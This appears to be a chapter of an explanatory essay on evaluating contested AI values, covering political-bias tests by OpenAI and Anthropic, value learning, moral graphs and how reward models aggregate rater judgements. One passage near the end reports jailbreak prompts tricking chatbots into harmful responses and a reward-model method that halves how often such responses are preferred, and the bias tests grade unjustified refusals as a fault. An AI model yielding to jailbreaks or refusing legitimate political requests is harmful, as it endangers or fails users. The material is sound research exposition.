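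OpenAI's test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*. The prompts ranged from neutral to emotionally charged. *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* adds that each prompt had a reference answer that followed the company's rules for its models. The test graded responses for five faults: belittling the user's view, amplifying the user's political tone, voicing political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing to engage without good reason.

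Anthropic compared a chatbot's answers to pairs of prompts that took opposing sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the chatbot to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens health care, and the other asks it to argue the reverse. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count as uneven. The set had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* (Stephen's Lighthouse), and Anthropic built it by combining political topics with common tasks. Besides even-handedness, the grader recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing perspectives and whether the chatbot refused.

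| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | About 500 single prompts | 1,350 pairs of opposed prompts |
| What the test looks for | Five faults in an answer | Even-handedness, opposing perspectives, refusals |
| Grader | An automated grader designed around reference answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 checking 250 prompts |
| Main result | GPT-5 models show 30% less bias than earlier OpenAI models | Even-handedness of 94% and 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5, 66% for Meta's Llama 4 |

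*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports the results for the Claude models and their rivals. These results cannot be compared with OpenAI's 30%, because the scales differ and the tests measure different things. A chatbot that matched every angry user's tone with equal enthusiasm, left or right, could do well on a comparison of pairs because it treats both sides alike. OpenAI's test would mark down each of its answers for amplifying the user's tone.

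OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including the many that presumably have nothing to do with politics, so it is a poor guide to how often political answers are slanted. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that the details of OpenAI's paper did not match its language of objectivity. He has a point, because belittling users and echoing their anger are faults in how a chatbot treats people, and a chatbot could avoid both while getting the facts wrong.

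Anthropic's check of its own grader against GPT-5 revealed a dispute about what even-handedness means. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. When staff read the answers, they found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair as even-handed even though one answer, while polite and neutral in tone, did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes this as a discrepancy in how each grader measured even-handedness. In the terms of Wallach and colleagues, the disagreement revealed a gap in the systematised concept, which needed to specify whether politely avoiding a request counts as equal treatment.

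Users' perceptions offer another standard for judging bias. Harrison (2025) reports a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular language models. Both Republicans and Democrats saw it. A company could accept that finding and still deny that its chatbot is biased, if it thinks bias depends on what the answers contain. But a company that wants people across the political spectrum to trust its chatbot needs to know how users perceive its answers, and neither of the two tests measures that directly.

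### One question, opposite verdicts

The choice of definition matters most when the evidence favours one side. For example, climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity has caused most of the global warming since 1950, while American voters divide along party lines. Asked whether it has, one chatbot might give each view two paragraphs in the same tone and leave the reader to decide. Another might answer yes, explain the evidence, and summarise the main counter-arguments in two sentences, along with the reasons most climate scientists reject them.

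A grader who checks for equal depth and engagement will pass the first answer and fail the second, while one who checks for fidelity to the evidence will do the opposite. Neither grader has made a mistake, and reading the answers again more carefully would not change either verdict.

One compromise is to require fidelity on factual questions and equal treatment on questions of value. This handles many cases well, including a request to state the case for one side, where the user already knows that the answer will be partial. It narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because evaluators can still disagree about how to classify a question. For example, whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question that economists have studied extensively and still disagree about. An evaluator who treats it as settled will penalise balance, and one who treats it as open will penalise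 a firm answer.

The United States government has put both standards into its purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". These are truth-seeking, which covers accuracy and honesty about uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 on applying the principles in procurement. A supplier could satisfy both on most questions. But if an official takes neutrality to mean equal space for each side, the two principles conflict on the warming question, and the official would need another rule to decide which comes first.

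### What an evaluator can do about it

The most direct approach is to pick one definition and publish it. Anthropic came close to this by releasing its prompts and grading criteria. People other than the developer can also supply the definition. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose collecting the concerns of people who will use a system or live with its effects, and turning those concerns into named constructs before anyone chooses a metric. In their example, a publicly owned rail operator wants an AI tool for screening job applicants. The staff's worry about extra work becomes "productivity", and the question of who benefits and who takes on new risks becomes "fairness and equity". But "fairness and equity" is as open to dispute as the question it replaced, so much work remains. It also helps to name the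 final score accurately. Critics would have less to object to in an "equal-engagement score" than in a "neutrality score", because the first is a narrower claim.

An evaluator can instead report several scores, as *Embracing Contradiction* recommends. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, similarly split misinformation into whether a statement is correct, whether people would believe it and how it would spread, each of which needs its own method. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, also argues for showing distributions rather than single verdicts, and compares language models' answers with the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey.

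Scoring systems separately on each standard sometimes lets people agree on a choice while they still disagree about which standard matters more. Suppose chatbot A scores 90 for equal treatment and 92 for accuracy, while chatbot B scores 80 and 85. Supporters of either standard will choose A. If B instead scores 80 and 97, the scores show the trade-off, but the buyer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more equal treatment.

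A more modest approach is to test only for behaviour that counts as a failure under every serious definition. A chatbot should not invent quotations from politicians, insult users for how they vote, or write a full essay for one party and refuse the same request for the other. Bean and colleagues recommend a similar approach for concepts without a consensus definition, which is to state what the concept excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, and similar sessions could help identify which behaviours people agree are failures. Passing such a test would rule out some clear abuses but would not settle the warming question.

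For a political chatbot, it is probably best to test first for the failures people agree on, since a system that commits them needs no further debate, and then to report separate scores for the disputed parts. A single definition is easier to defend when someone must make a yes-or-no decision and has the standing to choose the definition. Whatever evaluators choose, they will have to revisit it. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of car safety, where the industry first focused on drivers' errors and attention later turned to how well the car withstood a crash. In Europe, the idea of car safety grew to include pedestrians and cyclists, whom a sturdier car does not protect.

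### Does measuring neutrality change it?

Some critics think that measurement does more harm by shaping a disputed concept than by simplifying it. Johnson argues that instruments help constitute what they measure, so benchmarks shape what a model appears to be. Branford and Kraft cite RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic language that relies on an automated scoring service called Perspective. They describe it as the accepted standard for classifying toxicity, despite its biases and many conceptual limitations. The statistical models that scored Tim Clifford had the same effect in schools. Jacobs and Wallach report that high stakes encouraged teachers to teach to the test, which changes what effective teaching means in practice.

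The same could happen with neutrality tests. Anthropic published its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* partly to improve industry consensus on how to test for political bias. If other companies adopt it and train their chatbots to score well, users will see the same balanced, two-sided style everywhere and may come to think that this is what neutrality means. They would then have accepted a disputed definition without anyone having argued for it. A favourable label can have a similar effect. Jacobs warns that calling a system "fair" under a narrow definition may make inequities worse, because unequal outcomes are then officially described as fair.

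Her paper also contains the best reply. She observes that a system still implements some definition even when nobody agrees on one. A company that refuses to measure neutrality will still release a chatbot that treats political questions in a particular way, shaped by the people who compared its answers in training and the staff who approved it. Those people had a working idea of neutrality, but outsiders have no way to examine it. A caseworker who ranks housing applicants by instinct also uses criteria that outsiders cannot examine.

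The reply works against anyone who would give up measurement and trust unrecorded judgement, but it works much less well against the worry that one measure will crowd out the rest. A published definition can dominate an industry as easily as a hidden one, and perhaps more easily. When a company publishes its rubric, rivals and critics can still test the same chatbot with a different one. But if a government required a minimum score on that rubric before a chatbot could be sold, every supplier would have a reason to train for it, whatever the critics' tests found.

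## Can an AI system learn the purpose from human choices?

People who write a rubric or a performance target leave things out. *Value learning* tries to avoid this problem by inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. For example, a city might train a program on its caseworkers' past decisions instead of asking the council to define fairness. The methods are easiest to understand when applied to a single person, because there is no disagreement between people to account for.

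### Learning from one person

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from a record of what someone did and looks for the goals that would make those actions the best ones available. It expresses the goals as a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number.

Suppose a caseworker considers only an applicant's years spent sleeping outdoors and number of chronic illnesses. She scores each applicant as w × years + (1 − w) × illnesses, and a program has to find w from her choices. On Monday she houses someone with 10 years outdoors and 2 illnesses ahead of someone with 4 years and 5 illnesses, which requires w to be above 1/3. On Tuesday she prefers an applicant with 2 years and 7 illnesses to one with 5 years and 4 illnesses, which requires w to be below 1/2. These two decisions narrow w to between 1/3 and 1/2.

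The inference assumes that she chose correctly by her own standards. If Wednesday's decision implies a weight above 1/2, no value of w fits all three days. Most versions of the method therefore allow for some randomness in people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common assumption, that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, people usually pick the better option, but they choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value.

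With only two options, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A chosen over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that a reader will choose A about 73% of the time. Training works backward from choices to scores. If the reader chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If B beats a third answer, C, by the same margin, then A is 2 points ahead of C, and the model predicts that A will win 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

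The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 2 is not an amount of quality or neutrality. Developers also usually fit one set of scores to comparisons from many people, so a 73% preference for A could come from readers who all lean slightly towards A or from two camps with firm and opposite views.

### Letting the person teach

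Passive observation has other limits. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot watching someone make coffee should learn to want that person to have coffee, not to want coffee itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" replaces a robot's observation of a human with a game that the two play together. Only the human knows the reward function, but both are rewarded according to it, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the human has a reason to teach it.

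In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If she does what is best for her on her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but a robot that interprets her choice as teaching learns that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

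Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that simply collected the most reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, which also makes it possible to relax the assumption that the human acts rationally.

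In the game, however, the human knows her own reward function from the start. A caseworker who has never had to choose between a rough sleeper and an evicted family may work out what she thinks while choosing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction as well as revealing them, so a system fitted to their preferences at one moment can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. The system may also shape the preferences it is supposed to learn. If a chatbot's users gradually come to like its slant, their ratings will improve, and the ratings alone won't show whether the users changed or the chatbot became more neutral.

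### Values or mistakes?

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how well she pursues it, and an observer sees neither directly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the second part the *planner*, which turns a reward function into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation is not enough to work out what she wants. Any reward function (a description of what she wants) fits her behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner (a description of how she turns wants into actions). For example, a caseworker might be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does, she might want nothing and act from habit, or she might have the opposite values and fail every time she pursues them.

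When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that preferring simpler explanations does not help here. The absurd explanations are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify in detail when the person is biased and by how much. Reversing both the values and the planner in any sensible explanation also produces another explanation that is almost as short and predicts exactly the same behaviour.

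One of their illustrations is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out the odds from the cards. She may instead be attracted to Bob, want him to win so that he feels good, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. Her call is consistent with both motives, even though they are opposites in this hand.

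Similarly, a housing caseworker might give a flat to a family evicted last month and pass over a man who has slept outdoors for ten years. She may care most about children having a stable home, in which case she made no mistake. Or she may care most about preventing deaths but have underestimated the man's risk because he seemed well at the interview. A program based on the first explanation would keep putting families first, while one based on the second would favour the man to correct for her error.

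An observer needs an assumption to choose between these readings. If caseworkers judge risk accurately, the first reading is right. If well-informed choices are better evidence of values than hurried ones, the observer could show the caseworker the man's mortality risk and ask her to choose again. A change of mind would then support the second reading. If caseworkers report their reasons honestly, the observer could just ask her. These assumptions are sensible, but they do not follow from the record of her choices. Even her second choice would need interpreting, because she might have switched only because the figures made her feel pressured. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*.

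Value learning could still work despite this result. People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them, which suggests they share many normative assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose building one such assumption into the software, that most errors result from limited time and attention. The software would then give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. That would probably help with the misjudged interview.

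It helps less when the purpose is contested, because people who disagree about fairness may also disagree about which choices were mistakes. A council member who wants to prioritise families will see nothing to correct in the caseworker's decision, while one who wants to prioritise the people most likely to die will see a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. So whoever chooses the normative assumptions may settle part of the dispute before the program learns anything.

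### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Even if a program could separate people's values from their mistakes, some philosophers and computer scientists think it would still aim at the wrong target if it learned only preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, actual preferences, better-informed preferences, interests and values. These can differ. For example, a man might ask the housing office for a flat near his old friends, still prefer it after hearing all the facts, and be worse off there. Gabriel concludes that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, which doesn't require discovering the true morality first.

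Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference orders two options but leaves out the reason. A reader may prefer one chatbot answer because it is more balanced, because it is shorter, or because it is kinder to her party. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) makes the same objection to reward models, which compress these reasons into one score. This is a serious flaw in a test of neutrality, because a reward model trained on the question "Which answer do you prefer?" could end up rewarding partisanship if most raters belonged to the same party. Asking "Which answer is more neutral?" is better because raters then judge the answers by one standard instead of giving an overall preference, though they will still interpret "neutral" differently.

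Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an AI system by norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A rough comparison is a reference librarian, whose readers can be annoyed at getting a book they disagree with and still accept that the librarian's job was to provide it. On this view, users' choices are evidence about what the norms should be, but an answer isn't neutral just because it's popular.

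A different problem concerns the scores themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be *on a par*, meaning comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. If so, there is no precise exchange rate between them.

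The argument relies on the idea that if two options were exactly equal, slightly improving one would make it the preferred choice. Suppose our caseworker is torn between the rough sleeper and the family, and chooses each half the time. She then learns that the rough sleeper's flat would be next to his clinic. She prefers this to the original flat for him nine times out of ten, but she is still torn between him and the family. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit all three facts. The first makes the two original options equal, and the second puts the improved option about 2.2 points ahead of the original. The improved option should therefore beat the family nine times out of ten as well.

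A sceptic can reply that the person choosing has an exact exchange rate but doesn't know it. Her choices would look the same either way. But her choices do rule out the claim that this set of scores describes her actual preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's preferences really were incomplete.

Economists have traditionally argued for a complete ranking because someone with gaps in her preferences could trade her way to a worse outcome. She might swap the improved flat for the family's claim, since she has no preference between them, and then swap that for the original flat for the same reason. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a simple defence that others have worked out, which is to refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. She can then keep the gap and still avoid the loss, so a system that copies the gap need not be irrational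 either.

### Does pluralism defeat every utility function?

Spizzirri (2026) goes further in *The Specification Trap*, starting from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values often have no common measure. A *utility function* gives every outcome a single number and so ranks all outcomes from best to worst. If Berlin is right, no such ranking exists, so no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

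The inference is valid. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so they cannot represent two options that are neither better, worse nor equal. But the premise is disputed in philosophy, and an incomplete representation can still be useful. Zhou and colleagues think a single score works well enough when the objectives are measurable, comparable and stable, and can legitimately be traded off against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people are typically willing to make such trades within a particular context, even if they would refuse to make them in general. For example, a caseworker may have no trouble comparing two flats, even if they cannot say how much liberty is worth in units of equality.

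One reply to Spizzirri is to keep several value functions. Suppose a program scores applicants separately for urgency and for the benefit to children, with these invented results:

| Applicant | Urgency | Benefit to children |
|---|---|---|
| Rough sleeper | 9 | 4 |
| Evicted family | 5 | 8 |
| Third applicant | 4 | 3 |

As with the chatbots scored separately for equal treatment and accuracy, the program can rank the third applicant last without setting how much of one criterion is worth how much of another, but it doesn't rank the other two against each other.

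Spizzirri accepts that a system can represent plural values this way, but argues that it must still act. If it has one flat to allocate, it can apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. He objects to all three because a hidden weighting brings back the common measure, choosing arbitrarily means abandoning the claim that the system follows human values, and the system can't ask a person about every decision.

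This seems too strong. A city that draws lots between the rough sleeper and the family does not claim that either deserves the flat more, and it still respects its values by ruling out the third applicant. The city also doesn't have to consult someone about every flat, because the council can vote on a rule for a whole class of cases and change it next year. Zhou and colleagues also include among a system's possible actions asking for clarification, declining to answer and passing a case to a person. But Spizzirri is right that the scores alone do not authorise any of these ways of choosing.

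The other reply is that a system can stay uncertain about the weights. If urgency has weight w and benefit to children has weight 1 − w, the rough sleeper comes first when w is above 0.5. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to every weight between 0.4 and 0.7. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions while it still can. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot in their game can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act on its average estimate. Here the average is 0.55, so the program houses the rough sleeper, as it would with a fixed weight of 0.55.

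Being uncertain about the right weight means assuming that one exists. Spizzirri, following Berlin, denies this, and on this view asking more questions would not bring the program any closer to the answer. Using several value functions, with an openly chosen rule for hard cases, is therefore a better response to pluralism than uncertainty is.

Spizzirri limits his conclusion to specifications that nobody can revise any longer, and he accepts that even these are often adequate for tools that do a narrow job under outside monitoring. A housing list that the council reviews every year is very far from the kind of system he criticizes.

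### Learning values instead of preferences

Some researchers have tried to collect people's values directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, looking for a place that allows intimate conversation reflects something you value, while needing it to be open is only a practical requirement.

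The researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what a good answer should take into account. If a participant offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about their own choices and what they had focused on when making them. It summarised the result on a *values card*, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants reached the values card stage.

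The researchers linked the cards using short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. After merging duplicates, they had a *moral graph* of 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages, which gives a value more credit when the values it improves on rank highly.

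About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. After seeing a neighbouring value that others had judged wiser, 89% thought their own value's position was fair. These ratings were higher than those for a process in which people voted on short principles for an AI system. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started. In the abortion case, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose in the ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgements. It was the most common value among participants who had considered or had an abortion, and the researchers take its rise as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming experts in advance. This example is promising, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

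The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to present each move from one value to another as a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A stricter test would show half the participants the same pair of values with a story that presents the reverse move as the gain. If majorities approved of both directions, the arrows would mostly reflect how persuasive the stories were.

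The agreement on abortion is also narrower than it looks. Participants discussed how a chatbot should advise one girl, and people who disagree about abortion law can agree that it should listen carefully and help her find someone she trusts. This is useful to a company that needs criteria for sensitive conversations, but it does not tell the company how a chatbot should answer a question about whether the state should restrict abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues expect some conflicts to have no balancing value that both sides would accept, and suggest voting or separate personalised models for those.

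### What people would want if they knew more

An older and more ambitious idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in the early 2000s. He proposed that a powerful AI system should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* rather than people's present values. That volition is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The system would have to work out what people would want under those conditions.

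Knowing more could end disputes about facts, but thinking faster seems unlikely to make council members agree when they accept the same figures and weigh them differently. Yudkowsky's definition partly allows for this, because it applies where people's extrapolated wishes converge. But those wishes may converge on very little, and perhaps least on the disputes for which a city or a company most needs an answer.

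The result might also depend on how the extrapolation is done. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when questions come in a different order. In another study, some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. If the order of the arguments matters, one person could have several idealised selves who disagree, and someone would have to choose the right path of reflection. Klingefjord and colleagues worry that simulating what people would want treats them as black boxes, so nobody can check the system's answer against anything a person said. With a moral graph, a critic can trace each value back to the participants who expressed it.

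### What an evaluator can use

Learned values are most useful for finding out what people want, including things they would not think to put in a rubric. If caseworkers consistently pass over high-scoring applicants who have just left hospital, a program could detect the pattern, and the city could ask why. Interviews like those of Klingefjord and colleagues could suggest criteria for a political chatbot. If people make the same choice even after one option improves slightly, a single exact weight may misrepresent their views. It then makes sense to report a range of weights, or to leave the options unranked for someone with the authority to choose.

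An evaluator should state whose choices the program learned from, over what period, and which choices it treated as errors. LaCroix argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. A program that predicts caseworkers' decisions perfectly may still be badly aligned with applicants, whose choices do not appear in the data.

Using the same learned values for training and evaluation is particularly risky. If a company trains a chatbot to score well on a reward model and then reports a high score on that reward model as evidence of neutrality, it has shown only that the training worked. Ratings from a new group of people would be a better test, although they could share the original raters' idea of neutrality.

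Even good evidence about what people want does not settle what a policy should be. Suppose a program finds that caseworkers have given families much more weight than the council intended. The council could tell them to stop, or it could conclude that the caseworkers had noticed something it had missed and change the policy. It could not choose between these responses from the learned weight alone, which would be the same in both cases.

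## How can conflicting judgements be combined into one verdict?

A council that must respond to such a finding will probably vote on it, and the outcome can depend on how it counts the votes. The counting method can also matter when a company asks people which chatbot answer is the most neutral. Suppose 100 raters rank three answers to a question about the minimum wage. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others.

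| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by 60 votes to 40, so majority rule picks A. The *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, adds up each answer's support against all its rivals, and it picks B. Defenders of majority rule can point out that most raters prefer A to B, while defenders of the Borda count can reply that forty raters put A last and nobody puts B last. Both facts are correct, and asking more raters would not settle the choice if they split in the same way.

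Procedures like these, which turn many people's judgements into one, are called *aggregation rules*, and the field that studies them is social choice theory. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options. The classic complaint is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

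### The voting rule inside a reward model

Companies that train chatbots on human comparisons are using an aggregation rule, though they rarely choose it deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. They were studying the effects of *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as a rater's income or political party.

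The result follows from how developers fit the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, matches its actual average win rate. That average is the Borda count on a different scale. In the example, no three scores could reproduce all the results in the table. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of readers would choose B over A, although 60% of the raters chose A.

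The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any answer any score. Under those conditions, the Borda count is often harmless. If raters differ only through random errors that follow the same pattern for every answer, it ranks the answers by their average value to the raters. The Borda count is more of a problem when raters differ systematically.

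Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for their studies. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of users lose one point of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain twenty points. Mentioning the grant adds an average of 3.2 points per user, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

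Anonymous comparisons don't record how much each choice matters to the person making it, so the researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data. They also warn that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The verdict can also depend on which other answers the developer happened to collect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that DPO also follows the Borda count. In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about two answers. Raising a third answer's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% changes which of the two ranks higher, even with unlimited data.

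Near-copies of an answer can have the same effect. Suppose the company adds a clumsy paraphrase of A to the original example, and every rater places it just below A. A's total rises to 2.2 and B's to 1.8, so A now wins the Borda count. Language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide when two answers count as close.

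A step that looks like data cleaning can change the rule for combining judgements. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. This produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests and B wins one. A team that used only the majority choices would therefore train its chatbot towards A, while a team that kept the original splits would train towards B.

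### Recording the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of a single score. Developers can treat a wide range as a warning that something missing from the data affects how people judge that answer.

The researchers tested this method on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model had no information about which standard applied to each comparison. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves and how much from hidden context. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed, so the method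 had detected that the mixed data combined two standards.

The ranges also helped against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. A distributional model that scored each response by the bottom of its range did so for 13%, and was almost as accurate at recognising helpful answers (66%, compared with 68%).

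This test favoured the method because the researchers knew which two standards they had mixed. With ratings of political neutrality, a wide range would show that an answer divides people, but not whether they divide by party, by age or by what they think "neutral" means. Judging an answer by the bottom of its range is also a way of combining judgements, and it gives the strongest objectors the most influence. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but for a question about abortion it could let a small group veto any answer it strongly disliked.

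### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It would be convenient if some better rule avoided all these oddities. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one complete collective ranking without cycles. Arrow added two conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
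- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two. This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The only rules that satisfy all of this are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.

The Borda count fails the independence condition. In the original example, B wins when C is included, but A beats B by 60 votes to 40 when C is removed, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Majority rule satisfies independence, but it can produce a cycle in which each option loses to another. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

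| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Majorities prefer X to Y (12 to 11), Y to Z (13 to 10) and Z to X (15 to 8). Each option wins under a respectable voting rule. Z wins under the Borda count. X wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. Y wins under ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority.

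Collective choice is still possible under Arrow's theorem, and its results need not be arbitrary. Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson to be that a rule must relax the independence condition, so that the order of two options can depend partly on the others. Many rules do this without creating a dictator. Sensible rules can also agree with each other. If the forty raters in the first example had ranked the answers B, A, C, both majority rule and the Borda count would have picked A.

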